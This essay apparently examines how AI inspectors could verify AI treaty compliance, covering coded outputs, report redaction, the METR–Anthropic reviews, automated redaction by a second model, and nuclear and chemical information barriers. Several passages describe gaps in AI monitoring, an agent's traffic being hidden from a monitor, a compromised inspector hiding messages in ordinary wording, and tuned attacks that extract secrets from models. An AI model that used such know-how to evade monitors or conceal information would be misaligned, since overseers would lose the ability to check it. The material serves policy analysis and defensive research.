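Free reasoning matters most for small models, which are also the easiest to run entirely inside a sealed environment. In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026), a free draft raised a one-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 15.2% to 39.0%. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that the main danger with small models is a wrong answer in a valid form, which an output filter would let through.

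These experiments all used tasks with one right answer, such as mathematics and logic puzzles. Inspecting a developer's records is less clear-cut, and the instability in Rowstron's test suggests that the judgement will cause more errors than the form. An inspector that reasons freely first probably loses little accuracy by reporting in codes.

### A breach that isn't on the list

A list agreed in advance can't include a kind of breach nobody foresaw. When METR's staff member found that changing one setting at Anthropic hid an agent's traffic from the monitor, no existing code would have described the flaw. Nguyen and colleagues' proof doesn't help here, because it assumes the form allows the right answer. If the form doesn't, the inspector must give a wrong answer, perhaps the nearest code on the list or a misleading "true".

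The parties can partly avoid this by writing codes that describe effects instead of methods. A code such as "some activity escapes the logs" would cover the flaw at Anthropic, even if nobody had imagined how it worked. They can also add "other" to the list of rules. This ninth option raises the form's capacity only from 18.6 to 18.8 bits, and the remaining fields still apply. An entry such as "Other, serious, training code, record 88" shows where a further inspection should begin, though it doesn't explain the problem.

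An "other" code is easy to abuse. An inspecting state that supplied the model could build it to report "other" whenever it found a file the state wanted to examine more closely. A developer accused of breaking a particular rule can open the record and show that it didn't, but a report of "other" gives it no specific claim to refute. The agreement could limit how many such reports lead to further inspection each year, but a cheating developer could then plant harmless oddities until the inspector had used up the allowance.

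The parties would also have to decide what counts as "other", since a developer can fairly object that conduct no rule forbids isn't a breach. The agreement could reserve "other" for conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule or interferes with the inspection, such as hiding training runs from the logs. It would also have to distinguish "other" from "unsure", which means the inspector couldn't decide whether the developer had kept the listed rules.

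An honest inspector might still force an unfamiliar breach into a familiar code, or use "other" for anything difficult. The parties could measure both errors by planting unfamiliar breaches in trial material and counting how often the inspector reported them as "other".

Once a further inspection has identified a new kind of breach, the parties can give it its own code. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* offers a model for this, although it concerns AI companies that monitor their customers' chats. The company and the customer both sign a plan stating what the monitor may look for, and any change needs new signatures from both. An output filter could similarly accept only a list of codes that both parties had signed. Doubling the number of rules on the list would add only one bit to the code. But a developer that was profiting from a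 gap in the list could refuse to sign, so "other" would have to remain available for that kind of breach until both sides had agreed on a code.

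## Written reports redacted before release

Any list of codes leaves out the breaches that nobody has thought of. The inspecting party could learn about those by letting the AI inspector write a full report in its own words. Somebody could then remove the secrets before the report leaves the sealed environment. Developers and outside evaluators already work much like this, though people write the reports.

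Most of a report isn't secret. In the sample report on 47 training runs, a rival would gain nothing from the number of runs or the size of the sample. A redactor could release this:

> None of the 47 runs broke the rule. The closest case began in March. [Sentence removed.] The developer's monitoring software turns [words removed] back into ordinary words, and it did so accurately in all 200 passages checked.

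In a redacted report, an expert could still object that 200 passages are too few, and the inspector could still warn about a gap in the logs that no form had a code for. But somebody has to decide what to redact, and each obvious candidate has a reason to redact too much or too little.

### Who should make the cuts

The developer knows its own secrets best. Its engineers can tell which memory-saving trick rivals lack, while an outsider might think the same trick is routine. Showing the developer a draft also leaks nothing, since the draft describes the developer's own files. But a developer that has broken a rule will want to remove the evidence, and it can call almost anything in a training log a trade secret.

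A neutral redactor, perhaps an official from a third country, would have no breach to hide. But the redactor would have to read the secrets to remove them and would remember them afterwards, and so would be worth bribing. Neutral redactors would probably also cut too much, because the developer would blame them for any secret that got out, while hardly anyone would know if they removed a harmless sentence.

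The two sides could form a joint panel to redact the report. The inspecting party's member would then read the uncut draft, which the sealed environment is meant to prevent. A panel could therefore work with a regulator, whose staff owe a duty of confidentiality, but not with a rival state. If that member saw only the redacted version, the developer would still control the redactions.

A second AI system inside the sealed environment could redact the report, since it could read everything and keep no memory of it. But a model supplied by the developer might remove evidence of a breach, and one supplied by the inspecting party might let secrets through. Even an unbiased model would miss any secrets it didn't recognise.

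The developer could list its secrets before the inspection and let the AI inspector redact them from the report. The developer wouldn't know what the inspector would find, so it couldn't tailor the list to remove an embarrassing sentence. But a developer that was cheating could still list every detail of the forbidden training as a secret, so someone would also have to approve the list.

### How it works between METR and the developers

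At present the developer usually decides what to redact. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models, and has often read material that the public could not. For the first review, Anthropic shared both the full and the redacted drafts of its report, and METR (2025) found the cuts justified on balance and accurately marked. For a similar report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read five passages missing from the public version and judged the cuts against four criteria. But METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covered a report from February, did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave out non-public evidence.

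Developers' power over METR's own text has also varied. Four companies took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and none had a right to approve its publication. METR told readers that the companies had cut nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. For a review that METR published in October 2026, Anthropic could remove any passage or stop publication.

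*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published by METR in October, was based on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but METR relied more on the models' limited abilities than on Anthropic's safeguards. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

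Anthropic made no cuts to the review, so METR could tell readers this without describing the examples. Someone who had read only the public report could lower their opinion of the monitoring, while a rival or an attacker learned almost nothing about how to get past it. Anthropic may have had a sound reason for withholding the examples, since describing what a monitor misses can help people evade it. But the public report gave too favourable a picture, and nobody outside Anthropic could have known that without a reviewer who had read both versions.

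Anthropic cut much more from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR was assessing how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but found some of the cuts hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

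*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what remained after redaction. Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores gave a figure of 1.9. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. METR had also seen unpublished evidence, but readers can't tell how much it should change the estimate.

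It was not enough for METR to vouch for the hidden evidence, because much of it had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to weigh it. Another expert might have drawn a different conclusion from it. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

### A request from Parliament

Liam Byrne, chair of the UK House of Commons business committee, then wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to request either the complete report or an explanation of each cut, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026).

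Anthropic gave neither. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, gave one reason for all the cuts, that the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White, who heads the company's business in the UK and Ireland, accepted that the cuts made METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. Byrne (2026) replied by letter the same day, 4 December, that commercial sensitivity might justify not publishing the material but was no reason to withhold it from a committee that would keep it confidential. Byrne asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

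Byrne is right that a secret can be too sensitive to publish and still safe with a few readers. But for the developer, each additional reader is another person who might leak it, and a committee has staff and successors who may also see it. Anthropic has refused a legislature in a friendly country. A developer would be far less willing to show uncut reports to a panel that included officials of a rival state.

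### What state laws require

American states have started to regulate these redactions. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets a developer redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer doesn't need prior approval, but the published version must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as possible without revealing the protected information. The developer must also keep the unredacted text for five years.

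These rules cover documents that the law requires the developer to publish, such as its safety framework. They don't apply to a report that METR writes and publishes, where the terms depend on METR's agreement with the developer.

The first version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed, in June 2025, went further. It would have let state officials request a copy of the developer's safety protocol with only the redactions that federal law required, so the developer could have kept trade secrets from the public but not from the officials. Lawmakers have since rewritten the act to follow California's law more closely, and it takes effect in January 2027.

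Charnock and colleagues note that Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. An auditor who had read the unredacted documents would be well placed to say whether the redactions were justified.

The duty to keep the original may be the most useful of these rules for an AI inspection, because a developer that removes evidence of a breach has to worry that somebody will later compare the two versions. In a sealed environment, the parties could enforce the duty by recording a fingerprint of the full report before anyone redacts it.

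### When the redactor has something to hide

Suppose the AI inspector reports that a model has begun to reason in strings of raw numbers, and quotes the log. The developer removes the quotation as a trade secret, then removes the preceding sentence because it names the training method. The developer might also remove the verdict, claiming that "false" reveals the company's research direction.

The parties can keep the developer from redacting the verdict by sending it separately, through the output filter, and letting the developer cut only the explanation. But if the verdict is "false", the developer can still make it look doubtful by leaving in the inspector's reservations and removing the evidence that resolves them.

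A self-interested redactor could also remove less dramatic details. Anthropic's public report of August 2026 described the boost that AI gave its research as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

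The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's best guess, so a reviewer looking for false statements would have passed it. But it left out how close the estimate was to the threshold and how unsure the company was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Marking every cut would not have helped much here, because a mark only shows that something is gone, and a reader would have needed the missing qualification.

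One way to guard against self-interested redaction is to have a neutral reviewer read the removed passages and rule on whether each contains a real secret. This is less work than redacting a whole report, and the reviewer could look at only a sample. If one cut in ten is improper, checking 20 at random gives about an 88% chance of finding at least one improper cut. But someone hiding a breach may need to remove only one sentence. If a report has 200 cuts and one of them covers the breach, a sample of 20 will miss it nine times in ten. The reviewer should therefore read every cut in the passages that support the verdict and sample the rest.

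A developer can also be required to log a reason for each cut, as Byrne's committee wanted. If the developer has to choose between "training method", "security weakness" and "personal data", a reviewer can check the choice against the removed text, and the inspecting party can ask why an account of a logging fault counts as a training method. One reason for all the cuts, such as the one Anthropic gave, can't be checked this way.

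Charnock and colleagues give the evaluator a larger role. The evaluator keeps control of the conclusions and tells readers whether any redaction is material to those conclusions. METR has done this for some time. After its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR listed what readers had not seen: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. Sato wrote that none of it had affected the conclusions.

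An AI inspector could make the same statement by choosing one of three options in a single field: the redactions don't matter, they weaken the published evidence, or they hide evidence the conclusion depends on. The field adds at most 1.6 bits of information to the report. The inspector would have to choose after the redaction, with access to both versions, and the developer must have no control over the field.

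The reader has to trust whoever makes the statement. METR has published criticism of Anthropic, which is some evidence of its independence. But it also depends on developers for access, and companies it has assessed have given it free use of their models. A state that doubts its AI inspector's verdict gains even less from the inspector's assurance that the redacted evidence supports that verdict.

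### Redaction by a second model

Duddu and He have built and tested a system that could redact reports automatically. Their Trusted Model Environment runs a language model on private material inside secure hardware. To protect the secrets, it first changes the model that writes the answer, then checks the answer.

In the first stage, adversarial training, an attacking program reaches inside the model while it is working. It nudges the numbers that pass between the model's layers, within a fixed limit, in whatever direction makes the model most likely to reveal a marked secret. Duddu and He then adjust the model so that it keeps the secret despite the nudge. In simplified form, they look for the adjustment that minimises

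max [−log(1 − *P*)] + β × *D*

where *P* is the probability that the answer discloses a marked item and the maximum runs over all permitted nudges. *D* measures how far the model has drifted from its original behaviour, and β sets how heavily to penalise that drift. With natural logarithms, the first term is 0.01 when *P* is 1%, 0.7 when it is 50% and 4.6 when it is 99%, so training concentrates on the worst leaks.

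In the second stage, a different model, the monitor, reads every answer. If it finds no secret, the answer goes out unchanged. Otherwise a rewriting model removes the secret, indirect descriptions of it, and unnecessary detail, and tries to preserve the answer to the question. If the software can't parse the monitor's reply, it treats the answer as a leak.

In one test, a party submitted a private document and others asked a model questions about it. Some questions were ordinary, some were ones an attack program had tuned to extract marked items from the document, and some were indirect requests to describe an item or spell it out. The table shows the share of answers that revealed a marked item, even in paraphrase, with the range across three models.

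| Type of question | Original model | After adversarial training | After monitoring and rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0–2% | 6–12% | 0–2% |
| Tuned attack | 59–100% | 12–21% | 1–3% |
| Indirect | 49–66% | 19–34% | 2–5% |

Without protection, two of the three models leaked a secret every time they were attacked. Adversarial training removed most of the leakage under attack, and the monitor removed most of what remained. But on ordinary questions, adversarial training made the models leak more, and only the monitor brought the rate back down. In another test, where the model searched a private database, the training raised one model's leakage on indirect questions from 67% to 89% before the monitor cut it to 5%. An inspected party that installed only adversarial training could therefore end up worse off than with no protection.

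The answers stayed nearly as accurate. Duddu and He scored them from 0 to 1 by how many words they shared with the correct answer. With both stages, the three models lost only 0.01 to 0.02, because the rewriting also tidied up clumsy text that the training had introduced. On general-knowledge and common-sense questions, accuracy fell by 0.6 to 5.3 percentage points. One model, Gemma, had a larger drop, from 0.78 to 0.64, on a task that involved finding the categories several private collections had in common.

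Redaction also caused delays. An answer took two to three seconds to write, almost nine more to check, and another 29 if it needed rewriting. The rewriting delay would show which answers had contained a secret, so written answers would also need a fixed release time.

The secure hardware signs a record of which model wrote the answer, what the monitor decided and which model rewrote the answer. The parties can therefore confirm that an agreed model made the cuts and that no official intervened. No human redactor can give them that proof, although the signature doesn't show that the cuts were right.

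### From short answers to inspection reports

Duddu and He's results are promising for secrets that somebody can list. Duddu and He marked the sensitive items in advance with Microsoft Presidio, a program they set to find names of people, places, dates, email addresses and phone numbers. If Presidio missed an item, the training didn't protect it, the monitor didn't check for it and the test didn't count its disclosure. They therefore call their figures a lower bound on the true leakage. Presidio would have missed a technique for abbreviating a model's reasoning, because such a technique fits none of the categories it was set to find.

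They also dropped every question whose correct answer overlapped with a marked item, so the models never had to choose between answering and withholding marked information. An AI inspector will face that choice often. For example, the abbreviations are themselves the explanation of why the closest case was still legal, so a rewriting model can't remove them and preserve the answer.

Duddu and He chose a monitor from a different family than the models it supervised, but they used the same model, Qwen3-8B, as the monitor, the rewriter and the judge that counted paraphrased leaks. The count is therefore not fully independent of the monitor. If Qwen3-8B doesn't detect that a phrase reveals a secret, the monitor will release the phrase and the judge will probably count it as safe. Duddu and He also counted secrets repeated word for word, using simple text matching, which doesn't share this weakness,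 and again found low leakage. However, text matching can't detect paraphrases, and a report on training methods would mostly leak secrets in that form.

The models tested were small, with seven to nine billion parameters, and wrote short answers to reading questions. Duddu and He expect the method to extend to larger models, and others have used the same kind of training on models with up to 70 billion parameters. Nobody has shown how the method performs on a 500-word report about a codebase, where individually harmless sentences may be harmful in combination.

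Low leak rates also add up over many questions. If a rival could ask the system 40 tuned questions, and each had an independent 1% to 3% chance of extracting a secret, the chance of at least one leak would be between 33% and 70%.

### What the remaining text gives away

People also fail at redaction in simpler ways. In June 2023, while the US Federal Trade Commission was trying to stop Microsoft from buying the games company Activision Blizzard, the court released Sony documents on which somebody had blacked out figures with a marker pen. The figures showed through in the scans, and reporters could read that the games *The Last of Us Part II* and *Horizon Forbidden West* had cost about $220 million and $212 million to make. An AI inspection can avoid this mistake if software builds a new document from the permitted sentences instead of covering up the others.

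A compromised inspector can hide information in ordinary wording, and better software doesn't prevent this. Redaction therefore protects the developer mainly against an inspector that is honest but careless.

The rival's engineers can learn from the cuts themselves. Each mark shows them where to look, and its length can reveal more. If the report names a training method and only one of five known methods has a name long enough to fill the gap, they have identified it. Making every gap the same size solves that problem but still shows which sentences contained secrets. In a report of 30 sentences, any of which the redactor may remove, the pattern of cuts can take 2³⁰ forms, so it could carry up to 30 bits, more than the whole inspection form in the earlier example.

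A model can redact a report by rewriting it so that no gaps are visible. This prevents the rival from seeing where the secrets were, but it also prevents the inspecting party from seeing that anything is missing, so a dishonest redactor could remove the evidence of a breach undetected. As a compromise, the parties could publish only the total number of cuts and the reasons for them, and let a neutral reviewer see where the cuts were made.

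Releasing several versions of a report is riskier than releasing one. If a regulator gets a lightly redacted copy and the public gets a summary, anyone who obtains both can see what the developer wanted to hide from the public. Monthly reports carry a similar risk, since one redactor may leave in a detail in June that another removed in May.

Readers can also work out a secret from sentences that don't state it. In the redacted sample at the start of this section, the developer's software still turns something "back into ordinary words". A rival's engineer would soon guess that the model writes in a shorthand and that the developer keeps a key to it. To prevent that, the redactor would have to remove the last sentence too, and with it the 200 passages that an expert could question. The inspecting party would then read only that none of the 47 runs broke the rule and that the closest case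 began in March, which is little more than a verdict of "true".

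## Pass/fail outputs in nuclear and chemical inspections

If redaction leaves little more than "true", the inspecting party must again decide whether to accept a result without seeing the evidence. Weapons inspectors have worked on this problem since the 1990s. At some chemical plants, inspectors have set their instruments to report only whether listed chemicals are present. Nuclear-armed states have tested equipment that could do much the same for warheads, but no treaty has used it.

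### How an information barrier works

Suppose a treaty requires a state to dismantle a warhead, and the state presents inspectors with a closed container. The inspectors need to know that it holds a warhead and not a decoy. Plutonium gives off gamma rays at characteristic energies, so inspectors can detect it from outside the container. But a full record of those energies, called a spectrum, could also reveal the weapon's design, so the state won't let the inspectors see it.

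An information barrier is equipment that takes the measurement and shows only an agreed result. A computer inside compares the reading with what the two sides have agreed to expect, and a green or red light shows whether it matches. An attribute system checks a few general properties, such as whether the plutonium weighs more than an agreed amount and whether it has less than one atom of plutonium-240 for every ten of plutonium-239, a sign that it is weapons-grade. A template system compares the item's reading with an earlier one from a reference warhead of the same type.

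Attributes are easier to agree on, but a plain lump of weapons-grade plutonium could pass as a warhead. A template system is harder to fool, but the reference warhead has to be genuine, and somebody has to store its secret reading between inspections.

### Inside one system

Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, developed a template system called TRIS between 1999 and 2001. *Trusted Radiation Identification System*, by Seager, Mitchell and colleagues, describes a welded steel canister with two computers inside. The "red" computer handles the secret reading, and the "black" one runs a small keypad and a four-line screen. A steel plate about a centimetre thick separates them, and they communicate by light through pinholes in it. Once a measurement begins, they can exchange only whole numbers. The black computer looks up each number it receives and displays the matching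 stored message. The output filter for an AI inspector's fixed form would similarly send only an agreed code.

Inspectors check the equipment first, spending about ten minutes scanning the canister. The metal crystals in its welds form a random pattern that identifies it like a fingerprint, and the scan would also reveal any holes. The inspectors then type in a number, which each computer combines with its software to compute a hash. The result must match the hash that an identical machine, with software known to be correct, gave earlier for the same number. If the host can't predict the number, it can't store the right answer in a doctored machine. But the machine could still contain a hidden copy of the correct software and compute the hash from that.

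To make a template, the host and the inspectors each supply a random number, and the red computer uses both to derive a secret signing key. The operators measure the background radiation and then the reference warhead. The red computer sorts the gamma rays into 17 energy bands, subtracts the background and signs the 17 results. It stores them on a memory chip in a coin-sized steel case. The red computer loses the key when the power goes off. Neither side can forge a template later, because neither knows the other's random number.

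When another warhead of the same type arrives, the red computer checks the signature on the template, takes a new reading and calculates roughly

(1/17) × Σ (*m* − *t*)² / σ²

The sum runs over the 17 bands. In each, *m* is the new reading, *t* is the template's value and σ is the expected uncertainty, which includes an allowance for small differences between warheads. Random noise alone would give a result of about 1. The warhead passes if the result is below 4, so a typical band is off by less than twice the expected uncertainty. The inspectors learn only whether the warhead passed.

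### What the trials achieved

Another early American design, CIVET, came from Brookhaven National Laboratory. Its computer had no permanent memory for readings, so it lost them when the power went off. Several later projects tested information barriers on nuclear material or a substitute.

| Project | Partners and dates | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Trilateral Initiative | United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), 1996–2002 | Several kilograms of plutonium, with a Russian-built prototype, in 2009 |
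| Los Alamos demonstration | United States, with Russian observers, 2000 | A plutonium component from an American weapon |
| UK–Norway Initiative | United Kingdom and Norway, from 2007 | Cobalt-60 as a stand-in for plutonium, in 2009 |
| IBX | Researchers at Princeton University, 2010s | Kilograms of nuclear material in Nevada |

The Trilateral Initiative came closest to a real inspection regime. It was meant to let the IAEA check plutonium from dismantled weapons while it was still in a classified shape. By 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA had worked out the main techniques and drafted a model agreement, but neither state placed any material under the agreement.

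Norway has no nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to help it acquire them, so the two countries swapped roles for their 2009 exercise. Norwegians played the host, with a mock weapon containing cobalt, and the British played inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons. They could practise the whole procedure without risking secrets, but the exercise couldn't show how Britain would behave as host to an inspection of a real warhead.

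Later designers tried to make the equipment simpler. The IBX is a template system that could detect small differences between radiation readings, according to Red Pitaya's *Nuclear warhead verification*. Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser then built a version around the 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple II computer. The processor has only a few thousand transistors, so an expert can examine all of them. It is also unlikely that anyone making chips in 1975 planned to sabotage a warhead inspection decades later.

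Some projects ended because the politics changed. *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)* (Seager, 2007) describes an attribute system that Sandia built for START III and tested in 1999 at Pantex, the American plant that assembles and dismantles warheads. The United States and Russia never concluded START III.

The earlier INF and START treaties involved radiation measurements, but the inspectors brought their own equipment. Pantex has used a template system since 1994 to confirm which plutonium parts are in its containers, but the United States is checking its own stock there, so no one has to worry that a rival has rigged the machine.

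### Two kinds of mistrust

The host needs to be sure that the equipment reveals nothing except the pass/fail light, and the inspectors need to know that the light is correct. Seager and colleagues treat secrecy as the more important requirement and conclude that the host must supply the equipment. The inspectors then have to rely on a machine from the state they suspect. They also can't take it home to examine after the measurement, because it has handled secret readings.

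Two states in an arms-control agreement usually have no neutral expert to turn to. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) examined verification mechanisms in 31 arms-control agreements. In the agreements between two states, the parties inspected each other under 58 of the 61 mechanisms.

Britain and Norway designed their information barrier jointly, so that each country knew what every part was for. Inspectors can then choose machines at random to guard against any that depart from the design. Suppose the host delivers ten copies, and the inspectors pick one for the measurement and another to take home and dismantle. If the host has doctored five, there is a 28% chance (5/10 × 5/9) that the measurement uses a doctored machine while the inspectors dismantle a clean one. If they dismantle four machines instead of one, the host's best strategy is to doctor two, and its chance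 of success falls to 11%. These figures assume that the inspectors recognise sabotage in the machines they dismantle, which is doubtful for a modern chip.

The inspectors can also test the machine on objects they understand. The Russian prototype had an open mode, which displayed all the data from unclassified plutonium, and a secure mode, which showed only lights. Observers could watch it work in the open mode before relying on the lights. But a doctored machine could pass every test and then give false results when it received a hidden signal. The parties can make this harder by mixing test objects with real items in identical containers, so the operators can't tell which is which.

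Inspectors have no warhead of their own to use as a reference. They could choose one at random from the host's deployed missiles, since a state is unlikely to arm its missiles with fakes.

Even with these precautions, confidence in the equipment remained limited. *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (NG-TRIS)* reports that in the first TRIS, the device that sorted the detector's pulses sat outside the protective canister, and one programmable chip held data that the software check didn't cover. Sandia completed a second version in 2011. *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* (Hamel, Hammon and colleagues, 2024) describes a third, whose circuit boards face a direction that makes them easier to X-ray. In *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020) were impressed that TRIS needs so few numbers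 to identify a warhead (16 by their count), but thought inspectors would still have to gain confidence in its hardware and software.

The host also remains at risk. Hamel (2019) points out in *Physical Encryption of Sensitive Gamma-Ray Templates* that any machine that records a secret spectrum might leak it, even behind a barrier. Hamel considered measuring the warhead together with a mixture of radioactive materials and shielding, so that the recorded spectrum would no longer be secret.

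### Proving a match without recording the secret

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to compare two warheads without recording their secrets. In their illustration, a host has two closed cups of marbles and wants to prove that they contain the same number without revealing it. Suppose each contains 30. Out of the inspector's sight, the host puts 70 marbles into each of two buckets. The inspector decides which cup goes into which bucket, and the host pours them in. The inspector then counts 100 in each bucket. The cups must have matched, but the inspector doesn't learn that they held 30.

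If one cup held only 20 marbles, the host could put 80 in one of the buckets, but the inspector would have an even chance of pairing the cups and buckets in a way that exposed the trick. The host would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting through ten rounds.

In the warhead version, a beam of neutrons passes through the item and reaches a set of detectors, where neutrons leave countable bubbles in a gel. The cups represent a reference warhead and the item under inspection. The marbles in the buckets represent bubbles that the host puts into the detectors beforehand. If a genuine warhead lets about 1,200 neutrons reach one detector and the agreed total is 5,000, the host preloads that detector with about 3,800 bubbles.

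The host draws each preload at random from a Poisson distribution with an average of 3,800. Neutron counts follow the same kind of distribution, in which the variance equals the average, so if the preload were always exactly 3,800, an inspector who saw many totals could work out the secret 1,200 from how much they varied. With random preloads, the total has an average and a variance of 5,000 whatever the secret number is, so the inspector learns nothing about it. A fake that let 1,500 neutrons through would give a total of about 5,300, more than four standard deviations too high.

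This protocol makes a bare "match" much more convincing, because the inspectors can read the totals themselves instead of trusting a hidden computer. A Princeton-led team tested it in 2016 with metal cubes instead of nuclear material. But the protocol doesn't prove that the reference item is a real warhead, and it protects the secret only when the items match. If an honest host places a genuine warhead slightly out of line, the differences could reveal something about its shape.

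GlobalSpec reports another objection, that the inspector can't examine the template, the preloading or the detector itself. Sandia researchers tried to solve this with time-encoded imaging, in which a patterned shield turns around a detector placed between two items. Wherever the pattern blocks neutrons from one item, it lets them through from the other. If the items are identical, the total neutron count stays steady, so the inspector can watch it directly without learning what either item looks like.

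### Chemical plants

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has used restricted outputs in treaty inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists controlled chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 2 contains chemicals that could be used to make weapons but also have some civilian uses. At plants that handle them, inspectors can analyse samples for listed chemicals that the plant hasn't declared, but a full analysis might also reveal a company's recipes.

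The main instrument separates the substances in a sample and records a mass spectrum of each, a pattern that helps identify it. Software compares these spectra with the OPCW's database, which covers more than 5,000 compounds. In open mode, inspectors can see the full results and search commercial libraries of other chemicals. In restricted or "blinded" mode, they see only matches with listed chemicals.

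OPCW's *List of Approved Inspection Equipment with Operational Requirements and Technical Specifications* (2010) sets out the official rules. The instrument must be able to report only the presence or absence of relevant chemicals and suppress everything else. The inspected state can check these functions when the equipment arrives, and can refuse equipment it had no chance to examine beforehand. The rules forbid hidden data storage, and the stored data can stay at the site under joint custody. The inspectors supply the instrument and the inspected state checks it, which is the reverse of the arrangement with TRIS.

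In the first 13 of these inspections, between September 2006 and March 2008, the inspectors used open mode 11 times and blinded mode twice. According to OPCW's *Report on Schedule 2 Sampling and Analysis Start-Up Period* (2008), most of the states were confident that open mode wouldn't expose business secrets and accepted that it would help settle doubts about what a sample contained. Forman and Gregg (2014), in *Chemical Analysis in Verification*, count 68 sampling inspections by July 2014 but don't report how many used each mode. The early figures are therefore weak evidence of how often plants choose blinded mode now.

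The inspectors may have gained open access more easily because they work for an international organisation with confidentiality rules. A chemical company might be less willing to give such access to inspectors from a rival state that shared findings with its own companies.

### When the instrument reports a match

OPCW doesn't treat a database match as proof of a violation. Scoop's *Cablegate* (2008) reproduces a leaked American diplomatic cable in which OPCW answers questions about its first 18 sampling inspections. Eleven of those inspections produced matches. One found an undeclared listed chemical. The other ten included false positives, where the instrument appeared to detect a listed chemical that wasn't there. If OPCW had treated every match as a violation, it would have made far more false accusations than correct ones.

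The inspectors work with the inspected state and the plant's technical staff to find an explanation. In eight of the ten inspections with false positives, they resolved the matter from the spectra or from how long the substance took to pass through the instrument. In the other two, they needed a commercial library, which they opened with the inspected state's agreement. At the time, they could use the library only in open mode. OPCW was developing a blinded mode that could also use it, which would let inspectors check more possible explanations without seeing everything in the sample.

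If the doubt remains, the team leader can recommend analysis elsewhere. The OPCW describes a procedure in which inspectors divide each sample into eight parts: one for the inspected state, two for analysis on site and five for reserve. At least two independent laboratories then analyse the reserve samples. The inspected state can have its own part tested, so it doesn't have to accept the inspectors' result on trust.

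Restricted mode, like an AI inspector's fixed form, can't report anything that isn't on its list. In one of the first 13 inspections, the database had no data on three of the four Schedule 2 chemicals the plant had declared. If the plant had hidden those three instead, a report of "no match" would have been wrong.

### Many sources instead of one light

The IAEA's routine inspections, by contrast, check that countries without nuclear weapons aren't diverting civilian material to make them. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes three streams of information: what the state reports, what the inspectors find, and other material such as news, scientific papers and tips from other states. Analysts compare the streams and draw conclusions about each country roughly once a year. For instance, inspectors can compare a plant's inventory, which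 might list every batch of uranium, with their own measurements and earlier reports.

The IAEA learned the value of other sources after its inspections failed in Iraq. Its older system concentrated on facilities that states had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reports that Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections, which led governments to strengthen the system. A correct pass at every declared site would not have revealed Iraq's secret programme. Baker found no known major failures in the strongest system that replaced the old one.

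An agreement on AI could also combine sources of evidence, so that it relied less on an AI inspector's verdict. But the other sources must be able to contradict the verdict. Satellite images can reveal an undeclared data centre, but not whether a model inside it reasons in readable English.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Scientists in any country can measure the ratio of two kinds of plutonium. Two states can argue about the threshold during negotiations, but once they have agreed on it, each item is above or below it, within a known margin of error. The ban on unreadable reasoning has no comparable number to measure. Almost every part of Cankaya's definition of acceptable reasoning calls for judgement: the AI must need the text to do its task, the text must accurately reflect the AI's goals and actions, and human supervisors must be able to understand it almost in real time.

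Templates don't solve this problem. Warheads of one type are nearly identical, so a reading from one can serve as a standard for the rest. Training runs differ in data, code and purpose, and one legal run may look quite unlike another. Even if the states supplied a hundred examples of readable reasoning, somebody would still have to decide whether a new example was similar enough.

Some rules for AI are more like warhead measurements. If an agreement allowed developers to run only approved models, equipment could compare each running model's fingerprint with a list and show a green or red light. It could do the same for a limit on the computing power used in training. Simple software could make these comparisons without an AI inspector. But Cankaya doubts that totals such as computing power would be enough to expose secret AI development, because they reveal little about what a model is for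 or how it was trained.

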